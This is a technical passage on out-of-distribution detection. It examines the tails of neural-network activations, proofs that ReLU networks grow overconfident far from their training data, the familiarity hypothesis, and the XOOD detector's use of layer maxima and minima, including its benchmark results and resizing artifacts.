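The sum varies less in wide layers, which fits the usual view that wide networks are Gaussian. Wolinski and Arbel (2022), in *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks*, write that the Gaussian assumption can be justified when the number of units per layer tends to infinity, but that theory and experiments challenge it for finite-width networks.

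### Tails in trained networks

Much of the evidence on trained networks comes from engineers who compress them and must choose where to clip large values. *Convolutional Neural Network Quantization using Generalized Gamma Distribution* (2018) compared activations in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with several distributions and found that the positive values matched a gamma distribution better than a Gaussian. *Lightweight Compression of Intermediate Neural Network Features for Collaborative Intelligence* (2021) modeled the positive activations in a layer of ResNet-50 with a slowly decaying exponential. *QuantDemoire* (2025) reported roughly exponential or Gaussian activations in most convolutional layers of networks that remove moiré patterns from photographs.

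Gaussian, gamma and exponential distributions all have a tail index of 0, so these results mildly support using the Gumbel formula. But they describe the distribution as a whole rather than its tail specifically. In one layer, *QuantDemoire* found a correlation of 0.9916 between the quantiles of the activations and those of a Gaussian, and concluded that the main body is close to Gaussian. Its compression method, however, relies on the activations also having a few extreme outliers, which determine the layer's maximum.

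Kang, Yang and Rocha Neto (2026), in *IGLU*, measured the tails directly. They trained three networks with a new activation function and applied the Hill estimator to that function's inputs. The estimator averages the logarithms of the ratios between values above a threshold and the threshold itself, then inverts the average to get α. For a power-law tail, 1/α estimates the tail index. They got α = 10.4 for ResNet-20 (an image classifier), 23.2 for ViT-Tiny (an image transformer) and 20.7 for GPT-2 Small, which correspond to tail indices of about 0.10, 0.04 and 0.05.

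The indices are small and positive, but the Hill estimator always returns a positive index because it averages logarithms that are all positive. On Gaussian data it would give α ≈ 4.7 from the top 5% of values, and about 11.5 from values more than three standard deviations above the mean. Kang and colleagues list one α per network, without the cutoff or an uncertainty range, so an α of 10.4 could come from either a power law or a Gaussian tail.

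They attribute the lighter tails of the two transformers to layer normalization, which rescales the values within a layer. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because both transformers failed to train without layer normalization. ResNet-20, which uses a different kind of normalization, had nearly the same α without that normalization (11.28).

### Image size and the false-alarm rate

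Many convolutional networks accept images of different sizes, and larger images produce feature maps with more positions. Suppose an engineer sets a threshold that a layer's maximum activation exceeds on 5% of normal images, then runs the detector on normal images with twice the width and height. Each feature map now has four times as many positions. If the activations keep the same distribution, the layer is like four independent blocks of the old size, and its maximum stays below the threshold only if the maximum of every block does. The probability of that is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the detector flags about 18.5% of normal images.

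With an exponential-type tail, this amounts to shifting the distribution of the maximum up by ln 4, or 1.39, scale units. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Width and height, relative to calibration | Number of draws | False alarms on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| × 0.5 | × 0.25 | 1.3% |
| × 1 | × 1 | 5% |
| × 1.5 | × 2.25 | 10.9% |
| × 2 | × 4 | 18.5% |
| × 4 | × 16 | 56% |

The calculation assumes that a larger image contains new content. Enlarging a small photograph makes neighboring activations more alike, so the rate rises less, and it does not rise at all if every activation appears four times. Enlarging also blurs edges, which can change the activations. The practical remedy is to reset the threshold on normal images of the new size. Layers of different sizes need separate thresholds for the same reason.

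### Checking a fitted tail

Taking only one value from each image, such as its layer maximum, removes much of the dependence problem, because different images are roughly independent even though the activations within each are not. The fit then describes how the maximum varies between images, and the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) can approximate the upper tail of that distribution if the limit exists. The mixture of classes and the effect of image size remain problems, and the engineer still has to check the fit.

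One check is a quantile plot, which pairs each sorted exceedance with the value that the fitted distribution predicts for its rank. The points should lie close to a straight line, including those for the largest exceedances. Another check is to repeat the fit at several thresholds. If the GPD is accurate above one threshold, it is accurate above every higher one with the same tail index, so the estimated tail index should stay constant apart from random error.

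For k independent exceedances, the standard error of the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the tail index ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, provided ξ is above −0.5. With 100 exceedances and a true index of 0, the standard error is 0.10, which is larger than most of the differences discussed above.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) applies these checks to toxicity scores for text written by language models. The scores are not activations, but the statistical problem is the same. Zhou asked whether the tail index could distinguish models whose average score and average among the worst 10% were practically equal. Before the main runs, Zhou fixed a protocol that required both averages to be practically equal, at least 500 exceedances per model, a passed goodness-of-fit test and a tail index that was stable across thresholds.

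In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared one model with a copy whose inputs had random noise added. With 100 exceedances each, the estimated indices were 0.69 and 0.97, and both fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. The difference of 0.28 is hardly larger than chance would produce, since its standard error is about 0.26 by the formula above. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916.

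Zhou calculates that detecting a true difference of 0.10 with 80% probability takes about 1,570 exceedances per group, and a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,280. These are minimum figures because Zhou's rule also requires the confidence intervals not to overlap. In simulations with 1,570 exceedances per group, the rule detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time.

Even the large indices from the full run were wrong. The toxicity scores are probabilities and cannot exceed 1, so their index cannot be positive in the limit. At the 95% quantile, however, the fits gave indices between 0.9 and 1.2 for the four models. At the 99% quantile, one model's index was −1.01 because many of its scores were just below 1. Zhou then replaced each score s with its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which spreads out the values near 0 and 1. This brought the indices at the 99% quantile to between −0.18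 and 0, and the fits for all four models passed the goodness-of-fit test. The change of scale altered the tail indices but kept the scores in the same order, so a detector based on them would have had the same AUROC before and after.

The stability check caught another false result. At the 97% quantile, one of five thresholds Zhou tried, the indices of two models differed by 0.139 and their confidence intervals did not overlap. But one of the indices changed by more than 0.05 when Zhou moved the threshold to the 95% or 99% quantile, so the protocol rejected the result. Zhou tested four models on one set of prompts, and only one pair of models was similar enough to compare. The protocol has rejected several false findings but has not yet confirmed a real difference outside simulations.

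Separating activations by class makes it harder to get the sample size the theory requires. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the top 5% of layer maxima gives 2,500 exceedances, enough to estimate one index fairly well. Fitting each class separately leaves only 250 exceedances per fit. The standard error of each index is then about 0.06, so a difference of 0.10 between two classes would be hard to detect.

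Errors in the extreme value index matter more at lower false-alarm rates. At 5%, an engineer can read the threshold directly from the sorted maxima of normal images, without fitting a tail. At 0.1%, the fit starts to matter. Suppose the true tail is exponential and the engineer extrapolates from the 95% quantile with the correct scale. If the estimated index is 0.10 too high, the detector flags about 0.04% of normal images instead of 0.1%, and if it is 0.10 too low, about 0.2%. With 50,000 normal images, though, about 50 should lie above the correct threshold, so even this rate can be estimated by counting.

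## Why unfamiliar inputs raise or lower the largest activations

A threshold on a layer's largest activation catches an anomalous input only if the input moves that activation out of its normal range. Unfamiliar inputs can move it up or down. For example, a 3-by-3 filter whose three rows all have the weights −1, 0 and 1 responds to vertical edges, because it subtracts the brightness of the left column from that of the right. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an edge in a photograph where the brightness rises from 0.3 to 0.6 gives 0.9. A patch of clear sky gives about 0, because it contains no edge. The edge of a white digit on a black background gives 3, because it has the same pattern at a much higher contrast.

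Mathematical proofs exist for the upward movement, at least in some networks. The evidence for the downward movement comes from experiments.

### Why activations keep growing in a ReLU network

As long as no unit switches between off (zero) and on (positive), a ReLU network multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds fixed constants. The inputs that produce the same on-off pattern form a region, and there are finitely many regions because there are finitely many patterns. Each region is convex, so the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

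Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used these facts to prove that such networks become overconfident on distant inputs. The argument has four steps:

1. Multiply an input by a growing factor α. The scaled input moves along a straight line.
2. Once the line has left a region, it cannot return, because convexity would put the whole stretch in between inside that region too. With finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there.
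3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α·sₖ + aₖ, where sₖ and aₖ are fixed numbers.
4. The class with the largest sₖ pulls ahead by a lead that grows in proportion to α, so softmax pushes its probability toward 100%.

Step 3 also applies to the activations inside the network. Before ReLU, each one eventually rises without limit, falls without limit or stays constant.

A minimal example has one input x, one unit h = max(0, x), and two classes with logits h and 0. The probability of the first class is 0.73 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 10. If all the training inputs lie between 0 and 2, the network is more confident at x = 10 than on any of them. A detector that flags low softmax confidence would therefore miss this input, but a threshold on h set just above 2, the upper limit of h in training, would flag it.

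For negative x, h is 0 and both classes get 50%, no matter how far away the input is. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that no two classes have identical weights on the input within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this requirement very weak for a normally trained network.

Dividing the logits by a constant, a common way of making a classifier less confident, only moves the problem to larger inputs. If the constant is 10, the confidence in the example reaches 0.99995 at x = 100. Not every kind of classifier has this problem. Hein and colleagues also proved that networks whose units respond to the distance from stored training points give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from those points.

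### Scaling a single variable

In a table of hospital records, one measurement may be far out of range while the others are normal, for example when someone enters a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the argument to this case. As the measurement moves further out of range, the input again follows a straight line and ends up in one region. Ulmer and Cinà assume that every logit in that region depends on the measurement. Each logit then goes to plus or minus infinity, and the probabilities stop responding to small changes in the input. If the measurement also has a different weight for every class, the probability of one class approaches 100%.

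They then proved a similar result for ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. Their theorem covers four uncertainty scores: the highest class probability, the variance between the networks' predictions, the entropy of the average prediction, and mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree. As the variable grows, each score settles at a fixed value, so an input 1,000 times out of range may look no more unusual than one 100 times out of range.

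The fixed value can indicate low confidence. If two networks become certain of different classes, their average prediction is 50% for each, so a detector could flag the input. The theorem does not determine where the scores settle. Ulmer and Cinà suggest that this depends on how much the networks disagree. In their test on two-dimensional artificial data, large areas of constant uncertainty were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

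The assumption fails where a boundary between classes runs parallel to the axis of the scaled variable. In one of the paper's artificial examples, about 6.3% of the plotted points lay in a region where some logit did not depend on some variable. The one-unit network also violates the assumption, because its second logit is always 0. Its confidence still approaches 100%, so the assumption is not necessary for overconfidence, though it is sufficient.

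### Extreme confidence requires an extreme activation

These theorems are about a network's output, but the detectors use its activations. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) connects the two. If a network's last layer is linear, and the probability of one class approaches 100% as an input variable grows without limit, then at least one activation in the penultimate layer must also grow without limit.

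Softmax gives every class a probability above zero when the logits are finite, so at least one logit must become infinite as one class's probability approaches 100%. Each logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate activations plus a constant, and the weights are fixed, so at least one activation must become infinite as well. This holds regardless of what happens before the last layer, including whether the network uses ReLU.

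The proof allows the activation to go to plus or minus infinity, although the theorem statement includes only infinity. After ReLU, activations cannot be negative, so the maximum must rise. If the penultimate layer can produce large negative values, the minimum may fall instead while the maximum stays the same.

The theorem concerns a limit, and confidence can be very high without any unusual activation. With two classes, 99.99% confidence requires one logit to exceed the other by 9.2. If a layer has 512 activations, and each has a weight 0.1 higher for one class than for the other, activations of only 0.18 each produce that difference. An activation with the same weight for every class can also grow to any size without affecting the probabilities. So a detector based on extreme activations will miss some overconfident predictions and flag some inputs on which the network is not overconfident.

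Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that such a detector also misses anomalies that cause no overconfidence. They therefore add their measure of extreme activations to an existing score instead of using it alone.

### What the proofs leave out

Hein and colleagues state that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and real images therefore cannot be scaled to infinity. They still found the same behavior when they scaled up images of random noise. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. Networks can therefore be overconfident on images with valid pixel values, but these noise images do not resemble photographs.

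Tables of measurements fit the theorems more closely, since a numerical entry can be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Ulmer and Cinà leave categories such as blood type, which cannot be scaled, to future work, and they leave open whether their results extend to GELU.

Transformers have no linear regions, because their attention step multiplies activations by one another. Azizmalayeri and colleagues say this nonlinearity is why the transformers in their experiments were less overconfident. Layer normalization may also contribute. Many transformers apply it just before the last linear layer, where it rescales each input's activations to a fixed spread. This keeps the activations bounded, so according to the theorem the confidence cannot approach 100% in the limit, although it can still be very high.

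### Missing features lower the activations

The sky patch in the opening example gave a weak response because it lacked the pattern the filter detects. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that the same effect explains why the largest logit is a good score for detecting objects from new classes. They hypothesize that the logit is low mainly because the image lacks features the network learned, rather than because the network detects anything new in it.

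*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) explains that the usual training loss forces activations to be large on the training images, but nothing forces them to be large on unseen ones. It also warns that unrecognizable images can still activate a network's filters.

Dietterich and Guyer first counted strong activations in a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested on all ten. Images from the six known classes had on average about ten penultimate-layer activations above 1, and images from the four new classes had about six. Images from the known classes also had more activations above every other threshold except the very lowest.

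They then tested whether these activations came from the object or the background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and dogs, and blurred only the object in each test photograph. If an activation changed, it depended at least partly on the object. They used this test on photographs of seven new kinds of object, such as cats and buses. In the photograph with the lowest top logit, the object-related features that count in favor of the predicted class lowered the logit by 6.2 compared with a typical image of that class. All other object-related features together lowered it by 1.3.

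Across the 857 photographs of new objects, the same type of feature accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. In the photographs scored as most familiar, these features were stronger than in an average image of the predicted class. So the detector catches new objects that lack the learned features and mistakes those that have them for familiar ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which networks tend to mistake new classes, with high confidence, for the training classes they closely resemble.

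Dietterich and Guyer also derived three predictions from the hypothesis and confirmed all of them, but the results do not support it equally well.

- **Hiding a known object should make it look new.** Blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%, barely better than guessing. This is fairly direct evidence, because the blurring removes the features and changes little else.
- **Training on additional classes should help.** When a network for ten CIFAR-100 classes also learned 80 others, its AUROC rose from 75.7% to 88.6%. This fits the hypothesis, but nearly nine times as much training data could help for other reasons too.
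- **The largest logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance**, because the distance does not select the features that matter for each class. On the CIFAR-10 split, the AUROC was 88.3% for the logit and 59.7% for the distance.

The third result does not hold for all networks. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared the two scores on 44 ImageNet classifiers. The Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 42.5%, which was better than the 49.0% for the largest logit. The ranking of the two scores is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis about missing features, though this comparison does not refute it.

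### Do the peaks fall as well?

Dietterich and Guyer counted activations averaged over whole feature maps. Two later studies used the maximum of each map instead. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used Textures as the anomalies. In most channels, normal images had a much higher maximum than anomalous images with the same average. They attribute this to each channel detecting a particular pattern and responding strongly at the few positions where it appears. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, used the same two datasets with a different network and found a larger gap between normal and anomalous images for maxima than for averages.

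Textures may be a favorable choice for this comparison. A texture repeats across the whole image, so its response is likely to spread over the map, whereas a single object produces a peak in one place. Another result from Hassan and colleagues fits this explanation. When they replaced the channel averages with maxima in a nearest-neighbor detector for an ImageNet transformer, FPR95 improved from 54.5% to 36.5% on Textures but worsened on two collections of scenes, from 82.4% to 85.1% on SUN and from 81.0% to 87.9% on Places.

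Müller and Hein dispute the general claim that anomalies produce weaker activations. They measured the length (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the penultimate layer's activation vector. In widely used pretrained networks, they found that natural anomalies can have longer vectors than ImageNet images. They also found that the earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time.

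Images of a single plain color contain almost no patterns, and Müller and Hein found that they often produce small activations. In several networks, the Mahalanobis distance was also small when the activations were small, so detectors based on it accepted many of these images as normal. The effect of missing features is therefore most dependable for nearly empty images. For natural photographs, its size and even its direction depend on the network and the dataset.

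### A normal range with two ends

Unfamiliar inputs can raise or lower the maximum, so a detector has to check both ends of the normal range. Plots of layer maxima show anomalies on both sides of the normal peak. The one-unit network shows how a one-sided check fails. Suppose normal inputs lie between 2 and 4, and a softmax detector flags any confidence below the normal range.

| Input | h | Confidence | Softmax detector | Upper threshold on h | Both thresholds on h |
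|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, x from 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 88% to 98% | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Pattern missing, x = 0 | 0 | 50% | flags | accepts | flags |
| Pattern too strong, x = 10 | 10 | 99.995% | accepts | flags | flags |

The two effects can also cancel. If an input contains only a trace of the pattern, with x = 0.3, but has ten times the usual contrast, then h = 3, the confidence is 95%, and all three detectors accept it.

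The smallest activation before ReLU gives a second pair of thresholds. Scaling an input up tends to push the largest value higher and the smallest value lower. In an image with few patterns, both usually move toward zero because the filters respond weakly. A minimum unusually close to zero can therefore be as suspicious as one unusually far below it.

A detector that checks for both high and low maxima must split its allowance for false alarms between two thresholds, so it catches fewer anomalies at each end than a detector that checks only that end. Suppose the maxima of normal images follow a Gumbel distribution and the detector is allowed to flag 5% of them. If it flags only high maxima, it catches about 32% of anomalies whose maxima are typically 2 scale units higher than normal, but fewer than 1% of those whose maxima are typically 2 units lower. If it flags 2.5% of normal images at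 each end, it catches about 17% of the high anomalies and 61% of the low ones. An engineer who knows that one kind is more likely can give that end a larger share of the 5%.

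## Detectors built on each layer's maximum and minimum

A network with 33 activation layers produces 33 maxima and 33 minima for each image. Setting an upper and a lower threshold on each would require 132 thresholds, so Berglind and colleagues instead combine all the extremes into a single score. Their detector, XOOD, has two versions. XOOD-M measures how far an image's extremes lie from the training average, and XOOD-L uses a small classifier trained on distorted images.

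### Putting the extremes on one scale

XOOD runs an image through the trained network and records the global maximum and minimum of the values entering each activation function. These raw extremes are hard to combine because their typical size differs from layer to layer, and a layer's maxima can be skewed, with those of a few images far above the rest.

To reduce the skew, XOOD first applies the Yeo–Johnson transform, a power function that also works for negative numbers:

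```
T(x) = ((1 + x)^λ − 1)/λ                  if x ≥ 0 and λ is not 0
T(x) = ln(1 + x)                          if x ≥ 0 and λ = 0
T(x) = −((1 − x)^(2 − λ) − 1)/(2 − λ)     if x < 0 and λ is not 2
T(x) = −ln(1 − x)                         if x < 0 and λ = 2
```

The exponent λ is fitted to the training images. With λ = 0, maxima of 2, 3 and 8 become 1.10, 1.39 and 2.20. The gap between 3 and 8 is five times the gap between 2 and 3, but after the transform it is less than three times as large.

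XOOD then subtracts the mean of each transformed extreme and divides by its standard deviation, so a value of 2 means two standard deviations above the mean. The fit uses only training images that the network classifies correctly, but otherwise ignores their classes.

### The distance, worked out for two features

XOOD-M scores an image by a regularized version of the Mahalanobis distance:

```
D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ (M + C·I)⁻¹ (x − μ) )
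```

Here x is the list of an image's transformed extremes, μ is the average of these lists over the training images, and M is the covariance matrix, which records how the extremes vary together. I is the identity matrix, so C is M with a constant added to each diagonal entry.

Suppose a network has only one activation layer, so each image has two features, a standardized maximum a and a standardized minimum b. Images with a high maximum tend to have a low minimum, and the correlation ρ is −0.6. Written out, the formula becomes:

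```
D² = ( (1 + C)(a² + b²) − 2ρab ) / ( (1 + C)² − ρ² )
```

For a = 2, b = −2 and C = 0, this gives (8 − 4.8)/0.64 = 5, so D is 2.24. The table compares this image with two others.

| Image | a | b | D with C = 0 | D with C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High contrast, both extremes further out | 2 | −2 | 2.24 | 0.83 |
| Nearly empty, both extremes closer to zero | −2 | 2 | 2.24 | 0.83 |
| High maximum, but minimum closer to zero | 2 | 2 | 4.47 | 0.88 |

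Each feature is two standard deviations from its mean in all three images. With C = 0, the third image is twice as far away as the others because its combination of extremes is rare in the training data. If the features are Gaussian, about 8% of normal images are at least as far away as the first two, but only about 0.005% are as far away as the third. A detector that flags 5% of normal images would therefore flag only the third image.

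With C = 10, the three distances are almost equal, and the detector would flag all three at the same false-alarm rate. The constant makes the score depend more on how far out the extremes are and less on whether their combination is unusual.

C has a different effect when there are many features. If 66 extremes all have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the pattern in which they rise and fall together has a variance of 33.5, and every other pattern has a variance of 0.5. With C = 0, a squared deviation in any other pattern counts 67 times as much as one in the shared pattern. With C = 10, it counts only about four times as much, so a general rise in all the extremes has more influence on the score.

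Berglind and colleagues chose C = 10 by comparing AUROC across a wide range of values on the same anomaly datasets they used for testing. XOOD-M is not trained on anomalies, but its value of C depends on them.

The method uses no extreme value theory. With C = 0, ranking images by this distance is the same as ranking them by their density under a multivariate Gaussian, and the Yeo–Johnson transform makes the Gaussian a better fit. "Extreme value" in the paper's title refers to the layer maxima and minima that XOOD collects, and Berglind and colleagues fit neither a GEV nor a GPD to them. Their results are therefore evidence only about how useful these values are for detecting anomalous inputs.

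### Logistic regression on distorted images

XOOD-L feeds the same extremes into logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. Logistic regression needs examples of both outcomes, and no anomalies are available during training, so Berglind and colleagues distort normal images in four ways:

- They rotate, shift, flip, zoom or brighten an image.
- They blend two images into one.
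- They add Gaussian noise.
- They blur the image.

They also change the contrast of the noisy and blurred images by a random factor between 1/8 and 8. An image gets the label 1 if the network still classifies it correctly and 0 otherwise. They expect real anomalies to lie further from normal images than correctly classified distorted images do.

A weighted sum can either only rise or only fall as a maximum grows, so it cannot penalize both unusually high and unusually low maxima. XOOD-L therefore splits each extreme into two features, the amount above the normal mean and the amount below it. A maximum 2 units above the mean becomes (2, 0), and a maximum 2 units below it becomes (0, 2). Negative weights on both features lower the probability in either case.

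Berglind and colleagues choose the regularization strength by leaving out one type of distortion at a time and testing on it. This favors settings that also work for distortions the regression has not seen.

### Results on CIFAR networks

Berglind and colleagues tested both versions on ResNet-34 and on DenseNet, a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. The table gives AUROC in percent.

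| Network | Trained on | Anomalies | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Gram matrices | XOOD-L | XOOD-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.9 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 82.7 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 97.1 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.4 | 88.2 | 79.0 | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.3 | 58.5 | 72.0 | 87.0 | 70.7 |
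| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.9 | 60.1 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 43.1 |

On house numbers, XOOD is about as good as the Gram matrices, which are much slower to compute. The ordinary Mahalanobis detector in these rows had an advantage because it was tuned on a sample of the anomalies. On near anomalies, however, XOOD-M is worse than softmax confidence in every row and worse than guessing in the last row.

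XOOD-L detects near anomalies much better than XOOD-M, although both use the same extremes. This may be because XOOD-L is trained with labels to predict the network's mistakes instead of measuring distance from the average.

Berglind and colleagues argue that poor results between the two CIFAR sets are not necessarily bad, because the sets are so similar. CIFAR-10 has trucks and dogs, and CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks and wolves, so a detector that flagged all of them would make the network less able to generalize. This is fair for some classes, but it does not explain an AUROC of 43.1%. Overlapping classes would push the score toward 50%, but 43.1% means that XOOD-M usually rated CIFAR-10 images as more normal than CIFAR-100's own test images. Softmax confidence also clearly distinguished the two sets.

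The main claim for XOOD is that it cuts the average FPR95, excluding the pairs of CIFAR sets, by about half compared with Gram matrices. For ResNet-34, the average is 7.1% with Gram matrices, 5.2% with XOOD-L and 3.5% with XOOD-M. For DenseNet, the figures are 6.9%, 3.6% and 5.1%. Each version therefore cuts the rate by about half on only one network, XOOD-M on ResNet-34 and XOOD-L on DenseNet, and by about a quarter on the other.

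The version published in 2026 has a new subtitle, and its abstract presents a single self-supervised algorithm that matches the description of XOOD-L. In the abstract, Berglind and colleagues repeat the claim of a 50% reduction. XOOD-L's reductions in the 2022 results were 27% on ResNet-34 and 48% on DenseNet, which do not support that number for both networks.

### Results on ImageNet, and running time

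On ImageNet the strongest rival was ReAct, a detector that clips large penultimate activations before computing the logits. These are the AUROC figures in percent for ResNet-50, from the 2022 version:

| Anomalies | Softmax confidence | Energy | ReAct | XOOD-L | XOOD-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 80.6 | 84.2 | 92.0 | 87.2 | 75.9 |
| SUN (scenes) | 81.7 | 86.8 | 94.4 | 90.4 | 84.8 |
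| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 88.4 | 90.7 | 96.4 | 95.1 | 84.6 |
| Textures | 80.4 | 86.8 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 92.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 53.2 | 75.5 | 85.8 | 100 | 100 |

XOOD-M does worse than softmax confidence on Places and iNaturalist. Its small lead on Textures is hard to interpret because many images in that dataset show objects from ImageNet's own classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, both versions of XOOD caught all of the Gaussian noise images on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, while ReAct caught none. XOOD would therefore be useful to an engineer who expects broken cameras or corrupted files, but ReAct would be better for one who expects photographs of unfamiliar places.

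XOOD adds little running time because it finds the maximum and minimum in one pass over the activations, and the later calculation uses only two features per activation layer. In Berglind and colleagues' timing test, ResNet-34 took 1.45 seconds to classify 10,000 images without a detector, 1.79 seconds with XOOD-L, 1.99 with XOOD-M, 20.25 with the ordinary Mahalanobis detector, and 28.70 with Gram matrices. Across both networks and both CIFAR sets, XOOD added 24% to 39% to the running time, while the Mahalanobis and Gram matrix detectors added 1,246% to 2,717%.

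### Extremes compared with other layer statistics

To check whether the extremes themselves matter, Berglind and colleagues replaced them with other summaries of each layer and kept the rest of XOOD the same. They tried the sum of the activations, the share that are positive, and Lp norms, which are computed by raising the absolute values to the power p, adding them up and taking the p-th root. The table gives the AUROC of XOOD-M on networks trained on CIFAR-100.

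| Statistic per layer | ResNet-34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Maximum only | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Minimum only | 98.2 | 96.6 |
| Share of positive values | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| Sum | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| L1 norm | 93.6 | 92.2 |
| L2 norm | 93.7 | 93.2 |
| L3 norm | 94.7 | 94.0 |

The three norms are the best evidence that the signal is in the tails. As p grows, the largest absolute values dominate the norm, and in the limit the norm equals the largest one. AUROC rises with p in both columns and is highest for the extremes themselves.

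The minimum alone does almost as well as the minimum and maximum together, so a detector that uses only maxima discards a signal of similar strength. Adding the other statistics to the extremes improved results by at most 0.13 points.

These figures must be averages over far anomalies, because including the CIFAR-10 result of 63.9% would lower the ResNet-34 average from about 98.5% to 93.5%. The comparison therefore does not show which statistic is best for near anomalies.

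### Artifacts in resized images

Some of the far anomalies in these tests may be easy to detect for a reason unrelated to what the pictures show. Liang and colleagues made the cropped versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet by cutting random 32-by-32 patches from the images, and the resized versions by shrinking whole images to that size.

Shrinking an image can leave artifacts that filters respond to. Suppose a large photograph shows gravel whose pixels vary between 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging each block of pixels gives a smooth gray near 0.5, which produces almost no response from an edge filter. Nearest-neighbor resizing keeps only one pixel per block, so adjacent pixels in the small image can be 0.2 and 0.8. The vertical-edge filter from the earlier example can then respond with up to 1.8. One such place in the image is enough to raise the layer's maximum.

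*Detecting semantic anomalies (2019)* tested how much these traces reveal. Its detector uses no neural network, only a mixture of three Gaussians fitted to the pixel values of CIFAR-10. It scored 99.77% on resized LSUN and 99.03% on resized Tiny ImageNet, where 100% is perfect. It scored only 58.06% on cropped LSUN, but most of those patches have uniform color and texture, and a threshold on the amount of edges detects them with an average precision of about 87.5%.

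*CSI* (2020) traced the noise in the resized sets to faulty image operations. A simple smoothness measure detected these images surprisingly well, so the paper introduced corrected versions of both sets. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) shrank the original LSUN images with several resizing methods, ran the same detectors on each version, and found widely different results. Nearest-neighbor resizing came closest to the standard resized set and gave unusually low FPR95 values.

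For XOOD, Berglind and colleagues used the same sets as Liang and colleagues, after removing padding and grayscale images. Neither change removes resizing artifacts. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, softmax confidence has an AUROC of 80.2% on cropped LSUN and 70.8% on resized LSUN. XOOD-M does better on the resized images, with 99.3% compared with 92.6% on the cropped ones. So do the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the Gram matrices, which also use layers throughout the network. One would expect this if the artifacts mainly change the activations in earlier layers.

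XOOD's success does not depend entirely on artifacts. SVHN images already have CIFAR's format, and XOOD-M separates them from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly.

### Extremes on a standard benchmark

*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later detector, tests a similar distance on the OpenOOD benchmark. This allows a check of the extremes on other data, because OpenOOD does not use the resized LSUN images. The team, which includes several of XOOD's developers, had already published a conference version in 2024.

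The results list three relevant detectors: "Reg. Mahalanobis", "KNN" and their combination. The captions do not name the features behind the first two, but they are fairly clear from the numbers. The KNN averages on CIFAR-10, 90.64% and 92.96%, equal the published OpenOOD results for distances between penultimate activations. "Reg. Mahalanobis" almost certainly uses the extremes alone, since it scores 99.67% on SVHN, close to XOOD-M's 99.7%, and Rajasekaran and colleagues recommend global extremes for this distance.

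Tiny ImageNet gives a telling comparison with XOOD, since both teams used it as an anomaly for CIFAR networks:

| Trained on | Anomalies | XOOD-M, ResNet-34 | Extremes distance in *COMBOOD*, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 99.9 (resized) | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 99.5 (resized) | 73.7 |

The networks differ, and Rajasekaran and colleagues set C to 1 instead of 10. But these differences hardly affect the SVHN results, so they probably don't explain a gap of 13 to 26 points on Tiny ImageNet. Image preparation is the more likely cause. OpenOOD also classes Tiny ImageNet as a near anomaly for CIFAR networks, and the lower figures fit that classification better.

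The extremes do less well on the benchmark as a whole. Averaged over the far anomalies for CIFAR-10, their distance has an AUROC of 90.5%, about the same as the 90.7% that OpenOOD reports for softmax confidence. On near anomalies it has 84.8%, against 88.0% for softmax confidence. Results on the far anomalies also vary widely. The distance detects SVHN almost perfectly but has an AUROC of only 79.8% on handwritten digits, and 60.4% on the same digits with a CIFAR-100 network. Digits look nothing like CIFAR photographs, so an input can be far from the training data in content and still have fairly ordinary extremes.

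### Adding nearest neighbors

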